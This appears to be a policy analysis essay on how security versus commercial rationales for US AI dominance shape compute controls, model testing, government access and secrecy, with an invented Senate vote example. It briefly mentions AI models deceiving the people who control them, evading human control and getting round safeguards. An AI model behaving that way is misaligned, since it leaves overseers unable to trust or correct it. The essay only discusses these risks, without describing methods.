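# How the stated reason for AI dominance affects which safety measures are politically feasible

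## Two reasons for wanting to lead in AI, and four safety measures

AI dominance means leading all other countries in artificial intelligence, and it has been a stated goal of the US government since 2025. Governments that pursue it give two main reasons, protecting the country from adversaries and gaining growth, exports and market share. Officials, researchers and some companies have pressed for measures against the dangers of the most capable AI systems: limits on who gets the computing hardware, tests before release, government access to companies' models, and secrecy. The reason a government gives for seeking dominance may make each measure easier or harder to pass. It may also have little effect, if business interests and alarming incidents decide policy and officials find the justification afterwards.

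The two reasons can lead to opposite judgments of the same sale. On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip, which developers use to train and run AI models, to "approved customers" in China. The permission did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin designs. *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'* (Boak, 2025) quotes his reasons: the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. The US government would also take 25 percent, according to the German broadcaster DW. Six weeks later Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared the decision to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Both men represented parties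 with a stake in the decision, since the government stood to collect money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who might have used the chips.

### What counts as winning

The security rationale is that a country must lead in AI to protect itself from adversaries, which in US debate almost always means China. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, called it "our foremost enemy" in House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Under this rationale, a country wins by holding abilities its adversary lacks and loses if the adversary acquires them, however much American firms earn in the process. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, reports that some officials under President Joe Biden took a stronger view. They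 thought the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might gain an irreversible lead. For anyone who believes this, export revenue cannot make up for letting an adversary obtain the chips.

The commercial rationale is that a country must lead in AI to gain growth, exports and market share. On this view, the country's opponents are rival suppliers, such as the Chinese technology company Huawei, that compete for customers worldwide. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wanted most of the world to use the American "stack" of chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). David Sacks, then the chief White House adviser on AI, said he would call it winning if American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's computing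 power in five years, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. By this standard, even refusing a sale is a small loss, because the customer may turn to Huawei and stay there. Krishnan suggested measuring market share by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, but Axios pointed out how difficult that would be for Chinese systems.

Few speakers rely on one reason alone. Krishnan told Axios that the race concerned both economic dominance and national security. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that winning was imperative "for our national security and our economic prosperity" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The overlap makes sense if AI could be a foundation of both economic and military strength, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and the balance of power between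 states, suggests. It is therefore more useful to distinguish speakers by which reason they put first when the two conflict, as they did over the H200. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, said that the race was "not simply about market share" and that nothing was more important than national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

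Even a clear ranking does not settle what to do about a particular sale. Krishnan defended chip exports partly by arguing that they take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical growth, which a security hawk could accept. At the same Axios event, Amodei attacked them on commercial grounds, arguing that American chips improve Chinese models, which then win customers away from American ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren used both kinds of argument in one statement, predicting a stronger Chinese military and complaining that Nvidia would now serve China ahead of American start-ups and universities (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on President Trump's Clearing the Sale of Advanced AI*). The rationale does affect which evidence is relevant. Security arguments require evidence of what the Chinese military could do with the chips, and commercial arguments require evidence of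 where the customers would otherwise go.

Foreign governments may also disbelieve the stated reason. Washington justified its chip restrictions on national security grounds, but *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, noted that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had described them as economically motivated.

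### The race argument

According to the race argument, a rule that slows domestic developers lets a rival take the lead. People can make this argument for either security or commercial reasons. If their concern is security, they fear that the delay will let an adversary's armed forces or spies get ahead, and if it is commerce, they fear that a foreign competitor will sign up the customers first.

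Transformer traces the argument's use in Washington back several years. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Sacks applied the argument to state law in general. Fortune (2026) quoted his worry that the United States could lose the race if the states had 1,200 different AI laws.

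The security reason for wanting to lead may be harder to argue against. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, a choice with several legitimate answers becomes a yes-or-no question of national survival, and the case against regulation becomes nearly irresistible. That is a claim about rhetoric, however, and the idea of a race has also been used to support restrictions. According to Transformer, Biden's officials used it to justify cutting China off from advanced chips, and Trump's officials then used it to justify exporting American technology as widely as possible. Limiting sales to China does not slow an American company that trains models, so the race argument is weak against such limits. It is somewhat stronger when the chipmaker's lost sales are also counted as a slowdown, as they are in the commercial rationale.

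The argument is sound only if the rule delays developers meaningfully, the rival faces no comparable delay, and the benefit of the lead outweighs the harm the rule would prevent. Transformer disputes the premise that China is in the same race. It reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI applications through the economy. According to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars also tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race might encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Transformer's article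 draws on a paper that its writer produced with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so its criticism and the 2018 warning are not independent.

### The four measures

Compute controls limit who may buy, hold or rent the advanced chips that train and run AI. Renting matters because a developer can use a chip in another country over the internet, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from doing so. The controls are meant to keep a hostile government or reckless developer from getting enough hardware to build a harmful system. But permitted owners can still build what they like, so the controls may protect a national lead without making any model safer. Defenders can answer that a secure lead gives the leading country time to be careful. That is true only if the country uses the time that way, and the race argument gives it a constant reason to keep moving fast.

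Pre-deployment testing evaluates a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Developers might want to know about these early, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The company found the model highly proficient at detecting flaws in computer code, a skill that attackers could use to break into sensitive systems, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). Much of the dispute over testing is about what to look for. Chatham House noted that Kamala Harris, as vice president, argued in 2023 that AI safety covered personal and social harms such as disinformation as well as catastrophes. A test for hacking ability would miss most of the harms she described. Industry critics object that testing delays release, and the race argument is the natural one for them to use.

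State access is a government's ability to examine or use a company's model, including on terms the company opposes. Examination addresses the danger that officials who must respond if a hazardous product goes wrong know far less about it than the company does. A dispute over use arose in February 2026, when Anthropic asked the Pentagon to agree not to use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or to conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts, according to Klare. Hegseth objected to a private supplier having a say over military operations, while Anthropic objected to a customer having no outside limits on its use of the models.

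Secrecy means that a state or company withholds models, research, test results or rules from the public. It is meant to keep harmful knowledge from spreading. Anthropic and the administration at first restricted access to Mythos for that reason, though Klare adds that experts soon expected other companies, some of them Chinese, to have similar models. The objection is that secrecy prevents outsiders from finding faults. Huang made this point to the Senate when he argued that open models, which anyone can download and study, help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. He has a commercial interest in open models because he sells the chips on which people run them. Secrecy can cover government decisions too. The public got a detailed view of the licences for AI chip sales to China only on 19 November 2026, when Representative Brian Mast used a power in export-control law to release the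 records, as described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

### The US bodies involved

Five parts of the federal government do most of the work on these measures.

- The Department of Commerce promotes American trade and industry. Gina Raimondo, its secretary under Biden, said that she was "not a regulator", Chatham House recalled, although AI companies had to send the department reports on the safety of their systems.
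- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control bureau inside Commerce, grants or refuses licences to sell sensitive goods abroad.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also inside Commerce, tests AI models. Its name until June 2025 was the AI Safety Institute.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Since June 2026 it has also had the authority to decide which AI models are advanced enough for a voluntary government review before release.
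- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys and uses AI for the armed forces. It also keeps a list of companies that it regards as Chinese military companies.

The Commerce Department is thus responsible for both helping American firms sell and stopping some of their sales, so it acts on both rationales.

### Political feasibility

A measure is politically feasible if it can win and keep the consent it needs, whatever its merit. Whose consent it needs depends on its form. A statute needs both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, while an executive order needs only the president. The review that Trump ordered in June 2026 also needs the AI companies, because they submit their models voluntarily. Chip controls work poorly without cooperation from the other countries whose firms make chips and chipmaking equipment.

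A president can consent to a measure without agreeing with it, so new chip controls might become law even if Trump's opinion of chip sales doesn't change. In December 2026 Congress was considering bills to give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, thought Congress could put them into the annual defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). West argued that Trump would have to sign the bill because he wanted the military spending in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI safety, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent, and expected Trump to win concessions in exchange.

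Adopting a safety measure does not guarantee that it will last. Biden imposed reporting duties on AI companies by executive order in 2023, and Trump revoked the order by the same means on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he told officials to end the measures that had followed from it. By June 2026 Trump was issuing his own orders on the security of advanced models, after disputes with Anthropic and evidence that models had got round their safeguards.

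A control can also stay in force while officials permit much of what it was meant to prevent. The records that Mast released cover requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, of which BIS approved more than 879,000. Some approvals were for Alibaba and Tencent, which are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the licences date from December 2025 to May 2026 and that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so the records do not show how many chips reached China.

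## How a stated reason affects what government can do

The reason a government gives for seeking AI dominance has no legal force by itself, so it can affect policy only if people act differently because of it. This can happen in four ways, each depending on the one before. First, officials who claim a security purpose can use legal powers that they could not use for a commercial one. Second, their choice of power puts particular agencies and congressional committees in charge. Third, those bodies listen to some interests more readily than others. Finally, the stated reason affects whether the official who wants a rule or the company that wants to sell has to prove its case.

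### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they see security as a matter of survival and think scholars should study how an issue comes to count as a matter of life and death. The process begins when someone presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something people value. If the audience agrees, the issue leaves what the theorists call "normal politics", and the audience tolerates steps it would ordinarily refuse.

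Buzan and his co-authors applied the idea to the economy, the environment, society and politics as well as to military threats, so a commercial rationale can become a security one if a speaker persuades people that losing an industry would endanger the country. Something like this happened to American trade with China. US policy favoured economic engagement from the Clinton administration onwards, but *Narrating and Practising the US–China "Tech War"* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) describes a newer account in which the two countries' dependence on each other's technology threatens national security.

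Securitizing an issue requires an audience to accept the claim that it is a security threat. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of research on the theory, distinguishes an audience's moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. Political feasibility depends mainly on the formal mandate. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair lacked public support for invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament and the invasion went ahead.

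The theory is hard to test because its founders gave only vague criteria for deciding when an audience has accepted a threat. According to the review, one scholar proposed treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance. But if the new policy is the only evidence that people accepted the threat, their acceptance can't be used to explain the policy. A proper test needs separate evidence of what the audience believed, such as votes, surveys or records of deliberation. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, adds that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but offers limited insight into what institutions then do about it. Understanding what they do requires looking at the law.

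### Which legal powers a reason makes available

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, trace much of American chip policy to powers Congress has already given the president. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security can identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. It can also block sales between two foreign companies if American technology was used to make the product. Nearly every chip factory uses some American tools, so this gives Washington some control over most of the world's chips.

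The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president regulate economic transactions after declaring a national emergency, a term that presidents can define broadly. Trump used it against Huawei in 2019. Biden used it in August 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The security rationale let him do this after Congress had considered limits on such investment but failed to agree on a bill.

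The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers to direct industry towards national defence. Biden used it in 2023 to impose reporting duties on AI companies. It is also the legal basis for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. Before 2018 the committee process had formally blocked only five deals. Congress then gave the committee more power over critical technologies, and Bradford and colleagues judge that it is now almost impossible for Chinese companies to invest in American semiconductor technology.

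A commercial rationale gives the government fewer legal powers than a security rationale. Its typical tool is the subsidy, which Congress must fund, as it did in the CHIPS Act of 2022 with $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States. However, a president who wants to promote exports often has little need for new powers, because he can grant licences under the same law that another president used to refuse them. The security rationale therefore has a legal advantage mainly when the government wants to restrict something.

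A strong security argument lets a president cut off a Chinese customer fairly easily, but it gives him much less power over an American developer. Congress wrote the export and emergency laws to deal with foreign buyers and foreign threats, not to make an American company test a product it releases to Americans. The Defense Production Act was enough to require reports, but a general duty to pass a test would probably need a new statute. Without one, officials depend on voluntary agreement, as in Trump's June 2026 review.

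Officials may not use a power they have. Bradford and colleagues cite the political scientist Aaron Friedberg's work on the Cold War, when American leaders had good reason to talk about survival. Senior officials still resisted giving particular industries long-term help because they believed in free markets. Bradford and colleagues think that security crises push the United States towards intervention, but that the older preference for markets often returns once the emergency ends.

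### Who takes charge, and whom they hear

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory of why most policies stay the same for years and a few change abruptly. Two of its ideas are relevant to AI. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney, 2011) defines a policy image as the way people understand and describe an issue, and a venue as an institution with the authority to decide on it, such as a department, a congressional committee or a court. The image and the venue affect each other. Governments restrict tobacco when they regard smoking as a health problem and support the industry when they regard it as an economic matter.

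People who lose in one venue can take the issue to another, where the audience may prefer the way they portray it. Baumgartner and Jones call this venue shopping. The American tobacco settlement was one large success, costing the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ending tobacco advertising on billboards. Baumgartner and Jones write in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* that most of the action came from legal theories promoted by Mississippi's attorney general, rather than from Congress.

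Several congressional committees handle AI. The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversee export controls, which is why Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Banking Committee, and why the Foreign Affairs chairman released the chip licences. The Senate Commerce Committee deals with AI as an industry. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, held a 2025 hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and said in announcing it that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". A senator who wants to limit chip sales therefore has good reason to describe AI as a security problem, because that brings the matter to committees with authority over exports.

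The American nuclear programme shows how much the venue for a decision can affect the outcome. After Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took control of the subject, whereas most subjects fall to several committees that can check one another. Power Magazine describes the law as an "end-run" around that arrangement, and reports that from 1951 three members of the joint committee also sat on the Senate's appropriations committee for all atomic matters. The joint committee dominated the programme until the mid-1970s. A 1982 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the committee worked closely with the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, and that insiders made many basic decisions in private before announcing them.

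Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly. A small group controls the decisions, and a widely accepted image, in this case cheap and peaceful power, discourages others from interfering. The monopoly weakened from the late 1960s, when environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns. Cairney describes how they used public hearings on reactor licences to raise them, and how other congressional committees then took them up. The closed arrangement had been better at getting things built than at leaving a lasting mandate. According to the Bulletin article, the committee worked largely outside legislation, and Congress never passed a law making nuclear power the country's main future source of electricity. The comparison with AI is limited because private companies developed the leading AI models, whereas the nuclear programme began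 under government control.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies securitization theory to advanced AI, points out that security institutions can also classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programmes. Without the evidence, outsiders can hardly argue about whether the threat is real. *The Rise of Techno Nationalism* (2023), a report from the Washington think tank New America, criticises the belief that security should outweigh competitive markets, free trade, and domestic demands for civil rights protection and public transparency. Under that belief, some businesses lose influence along with civil rights groups.

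The contrast between the two main American chip policies of 2022 suggests that who benefits from a policy depends partly on whether an agency or Congress makes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its October export controls under existing authority. The CHIPS Act went through Congress, where Republicans tried to tie it to their aims on other government spending, Democrats added conditions on child care and workforce diversity, and leaders and rank-and-file members of both parties sought money for their home districts. Bradford and colleagues treat this as a weakness of American industrial policy, but the process also gave working parents and local economies a place in a law about semiconductors, which they did not have in the export rules. Chip companies had influence in both settings because they lobby agencies as well as Congress.

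### Who has to prove what

Two officials can agree on every fact about a sale and still decide differently because they start from different defaults. In a hypothetical case, officials estimate a 30 percent chance that a shipment of chips will end up with a foreign military. They refuse the licence if the exporter has to show that the chance is below 10 percent, but grant it if the government has to show that the chance is above 50 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes such defaults into its rules as a "presumption of denial" or a "presumption of approval".

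A commercial rationale favours approving a sale unless somebody shows that it would do harm, while a security rationale favours denying it, at least when the buyer lives in an adversary country, because a mistaken sale might be impossible to reverse.

An American company can usually release a product at home unless a law forbids it, so advocates of mandatory testing must show that the country needs it. The argument that the United States is racing China makes this harder, because advocates must also show that testing will not help China catch up. A security rationale can therefore put the burden of proof on companies that want to export chips, but on regulators who want to test models before their domestic release.

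If people think the threat is a rival country, delay seems dangerous and a testing rule seems to help the rival. If they think the threat is something the model can do, such as helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, releasing the model seems dangerous and asking the developer for proof of safety seems natural. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, proposed a law requiring such proof, under which companies would have to test their most powerful models and could release only those that passed or whose risks they had reduced.

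### Security talk as an obstacle and as a way in

The law professor Gilad Abiri thinks that the fear of China prevails in practice. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dropping oversight of AI makes a country safer because it will then win the race. He says this belief assumes that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that the lead does more for security than the missing oversight would have done.

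Abiri disputes all three. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, which leaves little time to benefit from a lead. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing their uncertainty about liability. In his account, the belief survives partly because it makes safeguards politically risky to propose. A legislator who proposes them has to answer the charge of helping the Chinese Communist Party, and most would rather not. The tech companies and politicians who benefit from the belief also keep repeating it.

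Abiri's own examples suggest that his argument is weaker than he makes it sound. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI but did not enact it, even though supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Abiri also finds a Regulation Sacrifice in China, where the government's July 2023 rules dropped a plan to license all generative AI services but kept the security assessments and the requirement to uphold "core socialist values". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* observes that the Chinese government regards threats to social stability as security threats. Security concerns therefore helped to preserve the rules about what a model may say.

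The opposing view is that security is the one reason for regulation that many American sceptics will accept. Bradford and colleagues describe a political tradition in which people expect the government to leave technology markets alone except to protect national security. They add that a hawkish policy towards China is one of the few things the two parties agree on, and that treating advanced chips as a security concern helped make both subsidies and new regulation possible. Advocates of AI oversight might therefore do better to talk about hackers and hostile states than about fairness or consumer protection.

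Wilson, then at the advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, argued that testing keeps dangerous abilities from hostile users, and that a test before public release does not stop the armed forces from getting a model early. She also tried to weaken the race argument by pointing to the low cost of testing. She estimated that a good set of tests cost about $235,000 in 2024, or 0.12 percent of the $191 million that Google spent on training its Gemini model. This addresses only part of that argument, because a company in a race worries more about losing weeks than about paying for tests.

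The evidence from chips does not settle whether this approach would work for testing. Subsidies give American companies money, and export controls restrict what they sell to foreigners. Neither regulates how a company develops models for American customers. Bradford and colleagues have shown that security arguments can win support for government intervention in general, but not that they can win support for supervising domestic developers. Trump's 2026 testing order comes closer to such supervision, but it is voluntary.

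The dispute also depends on which danger people have in mind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States could lose the race, that racing could cause a war, and that people could lose control of AI systems far more intelligent than they are. An American company could cause this loss of control on its own, so restricting China alone would not prevent it. If officials came to see loss of control as a threat to national survival, the security rationale would support testing at home. As long as "security" mainly means staying ahead of China, Abiri's prediction is more plausible.

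### An invented vote

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how changing the stated reason for a bill can help it while also changing its contents. A US Senate bill would require AI companies to test powerful models for a wide range of dangers before release. It needs 60 votes to end debate. Its sponsors first present it as a way to protect the public, and 48 senators support it.

The sponsors then start calling the bill a security measure, without changing its text. Sixteen senators who opposed it now support it, because they accept security as a reason for intervening in a market. Six of the original 48 supporters drop out, because they fear that the intelligence agencies will run the tests and keep the results secret. The bill now has 58 votes. To win over more senators, the sponsors limit the tests to two dangers, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Four more senators agree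 to support it, bringing the total to 62.

| Version of the bill | Votes gained | Votes lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of tests, to protect the public | – | – | 48 |
| Same tests, for national security | 16 | 6 | 58 |
| Cyber and biological tests only, for national security | 4 | 0 | 62 |

To win the last four votes, the sponsors dropped every test except those for hacking and biology. The original bill could have covered fraud, disinformation and discrimination, as well as model behavior, such as whether a model deceives the people who are supposed to control it. Under the final bill, a model that is bad at hacking and biology could pass even if it deceived its developers.

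The sponsors may have conceded more than they needed to. They were two votes short and gained four, so a smaller concession might have been enough if two of the four had accepted it. They were also lucky that nobody left. Of the 62 supporters, 42 had backed the bill from the beginning, when it covered a wide range of harms. If three of them had voted against the narrow version, it would have failed with 59 votes.

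The security rationale added ten votes and changing the bill added four, so the 14-vote difference between the first and last totals overstates the effect of the rationale. Comparing support for a measure under different rationales shows their effect only if the measure stays the same. Here the two changes may be connected, since a security argument makes a test for bioweapons seem essential and a test for discrimination seem irrelevant.

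### The possibility that the reason comes last

The rival explanation is that interests or incidents determine what a government does, and officials choose a suitable reason afterwards. On this view, the sponsors in the example would have won or lost depending on which companies opposed them, or whether a serious cyberattack happened that month, whatever argument they chose.

The way officials handle security rules offers some support for this. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises American policy for assuming that a model's danger grows with the computing used to train it. The paper argues that officials can easily renegotiate the computing thresholds whenever domestic priorities shift, because "AI weaponization" has no settled definition. Security policy then becomes a way of fighting over industrial competitiveness. If the paper is right, officials can still justify the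 limits on security grounds while business interests decide where they are set.

Lobbyists also fit the reason to the audience. Responsible Statecraft's opinion article *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* describes industry advocates making economic arguments widely against California's AI safety bill, while national security arguments seemed especially powerful in Washington. But the article also contains evidence against the strict form of the rival explanation, in which the decision would have been the same whatever lobbyists said. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes AI regulation, said that policymakers who had favoured regulation changed their position when he brought up China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Lobbyists may therefore change minds even with reasons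 they chose cynically.

The version that emphasises incidents has a similar difficulty. Disasters draw attention, but people can still disagree about their causes and remedies. Cairney notes that Western attention to environmental policy peaked in 1989 after an Exxon tanker spilled oil in Alaska. After the 1992 riots in Los Angeles, however, various people blamed police racism, weak immigration controls, the failure of earlier social programmes and a "poverty of values", and each diagnosis implied a different policy. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, officials might test models, keep them secret, restrict chips or tell American developers to move faster. The attack might make some response inevitable, but the prevailing rationale might still affect which one officials choose.

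Timing is one kind of evidence that could help to tell the explanations apart. If the stated reason has an effect of its own, a change in the reason should come before a change in the measure, during a period with no new incident and no major shift in who stands to profit. If the rival explanation is right, the lobbying or the incident should come first, and officials should be able to replace one reason with another while the measure stays the same. Internal records, where they exist, are better evidence of timing than public speeches, which are poor evidence because officials may have made up their minds months earlier.

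Another test of a stated reason is whether people follow it when it goes against their interests. A company that asks for government help on security grounds should accept security restrictions that reduce its sales, and an agency that wants to promote exports should be willing to approve a sale that embarrasses it politically. People who drop a reason as soon as it works against them were probably using it to get something they already wanted. If they keep to it, the reason has at least limited their own choices, though it may not have persuaded anyone else.

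The most direct evidence would come from comparing cases that differ only in the stated reason. Surveys can do this by describing the same measure to everyone and randomly varying the justification. Governments sometimes provide a rougher comparison, for example when two countries with different rationales respond to the same incident. If support and policy turn out the same, the reason probably does not matter much. Surveys control the comparison far better, but they mostly measure public opinion, and governments can formally authorize a measure without public support.

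## What the strategy documents say

Nearly all the main American documents on AI give both security and the economy as reasons for wanting to lead. President Biden gave both in October 2023, and President Trump has done so repeatedly since January 2025. The two administrations differ more over what threatens the country. Biden wrote about dangers from AI itself as well as from foreign rivals, while Trump's officials have written mostly about rivals and about regulations that might help those rivals.

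### From governing AI to dominating it

In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023, in Georgetown University's AGORA database), Biden set out eight principles, beginning with safety and security and also covering competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. He said the speed of AI progress compelled the United States to lead "for the sake of our security, economy, and society", but he counted "pioneering those systems and safeguards needed to deploy technology responsibly" as part of leadership. If safeguards are part of leadership, the argument that they would slow the country down in a race is much weaker, because a country can get ahead by developing good tests.

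In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which had a narrower purpose. He made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to let the government test their models before release. He also told the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. Biden had already used the Defense Production Act to impose the reporting duties in his 2023 order, so the memorandum's stated reason, national security, was closer to the legal basis for those duties.

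Trump's Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made dominance the stated aim of US AI policy. Its one-sentence policy section says dominance is meant to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed that policy. A testing programme could therefore fail the review for slowing companies down, even if it made models safer.

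The purpose clauses are also political statements. In Order 14365, issued in December 2025 and aimed at state AI laws, Trump says he used Order 14179 to revoke his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the relevant federal law, he had in fact revoked Biden's order three days before Order 14179, with Order 14148.

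Trump's National Security Strategy of November 2025 mentions AI only briefly, alongside biotechnology and quantum computing. It says that American technology and standards in these fields should "drive the world forward", and offers better commercial treatment to countries that align their export controls with American ones.

| Document | Main rationale | Short quotation | Compute controls | Pre-deployment testing | State access | Secrecy |
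|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Safety and rights, with leadership | "both promise and peril" | Reports on large computing clusters and some foreign cloud customers | Testing guidelines; developers of the most powerful models report results | Commerce Department receives the reports | Review of models that anyone can download |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Security | "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives" (from the title) | More secure chip supply chains | Voluntary, through the AI Safety Institute | Wider military and intelligence use | Classified tests; protection of developers from spies |
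| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Both | "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" | No position | Review of measures taken under Order 14110 | Review of measures taken under Order 14110 | No position |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Both | "broad economic and military benefits" | Exports to allies, stricter enforcement against adversaries | Security evaluations in partnership with developers | Priority use of private computing in an emergency | Support for open models; protection against theft |
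| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Both | "drive the world forward" | Better terms for countries that align their export controls | No position | No position | Opposition to industrial espionage |

Testing of AI models continued under Trump but covered fewer dangers. Biden's order gave helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception as examples of what could make a model a serious risk. In the Action Plan, Trump's officials kept tests for cyberattacks and weapons and added checks for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, but did not list evasion of human control among the risks to evaluate. They also told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks.

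The sponsors of the invented Senate bill dropped the same kinds of test when they narrowed it to win votes. Other tests may have survived because they fit the security rationale. Trump's officials may also have disliked the tests for discrimination and misinformation for reasons unrelated to China. The documents are consistent with either explanation.

The Plan includes some research on controlling AI, which it justifies on security grounds. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. It therefore recommends a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding models, controlling them and making them resistant to attack.

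### Passages in the Action Plan that conflict

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the longest statement of the policy. It opens with a quotation from Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The introduction then measures success commercially, saying that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser. *AI Action Plan*, the summary on the government's AI website, replaces "military" with "security".

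AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the recommendations, which include both selling more chips and restricting their sale. Officials wanted to export the full range of American AI technology to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and called failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" because customers would turn to rivals. They also described denying adversaries advanced computing as a matter of national security. They proposed checking the location of chips, monitoring countries where buyers might divert them, and adding controls on the parts of chipmaking machines.

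These aims are compatible if the government can tell allies from adversaries and chips stay where the seller sends them. However, each sale to an ally gives officials more chips to track, and the Plan predicts that some will end up elsewhere. Allies would also receive mixed messages, because the Plan invites them to buy American technology but suggests tariffs if they sell China products that American firms may not.

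The support for open models is harder to reconcile with the rest. Officials argued that these models, which anyone can download and change, help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards built on American values. But they also wanted to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment" and to prevent malicious actors from misusing American technology. A company can sell chips to Japan and not to China, but it can't limit an openly published model to certain countries.

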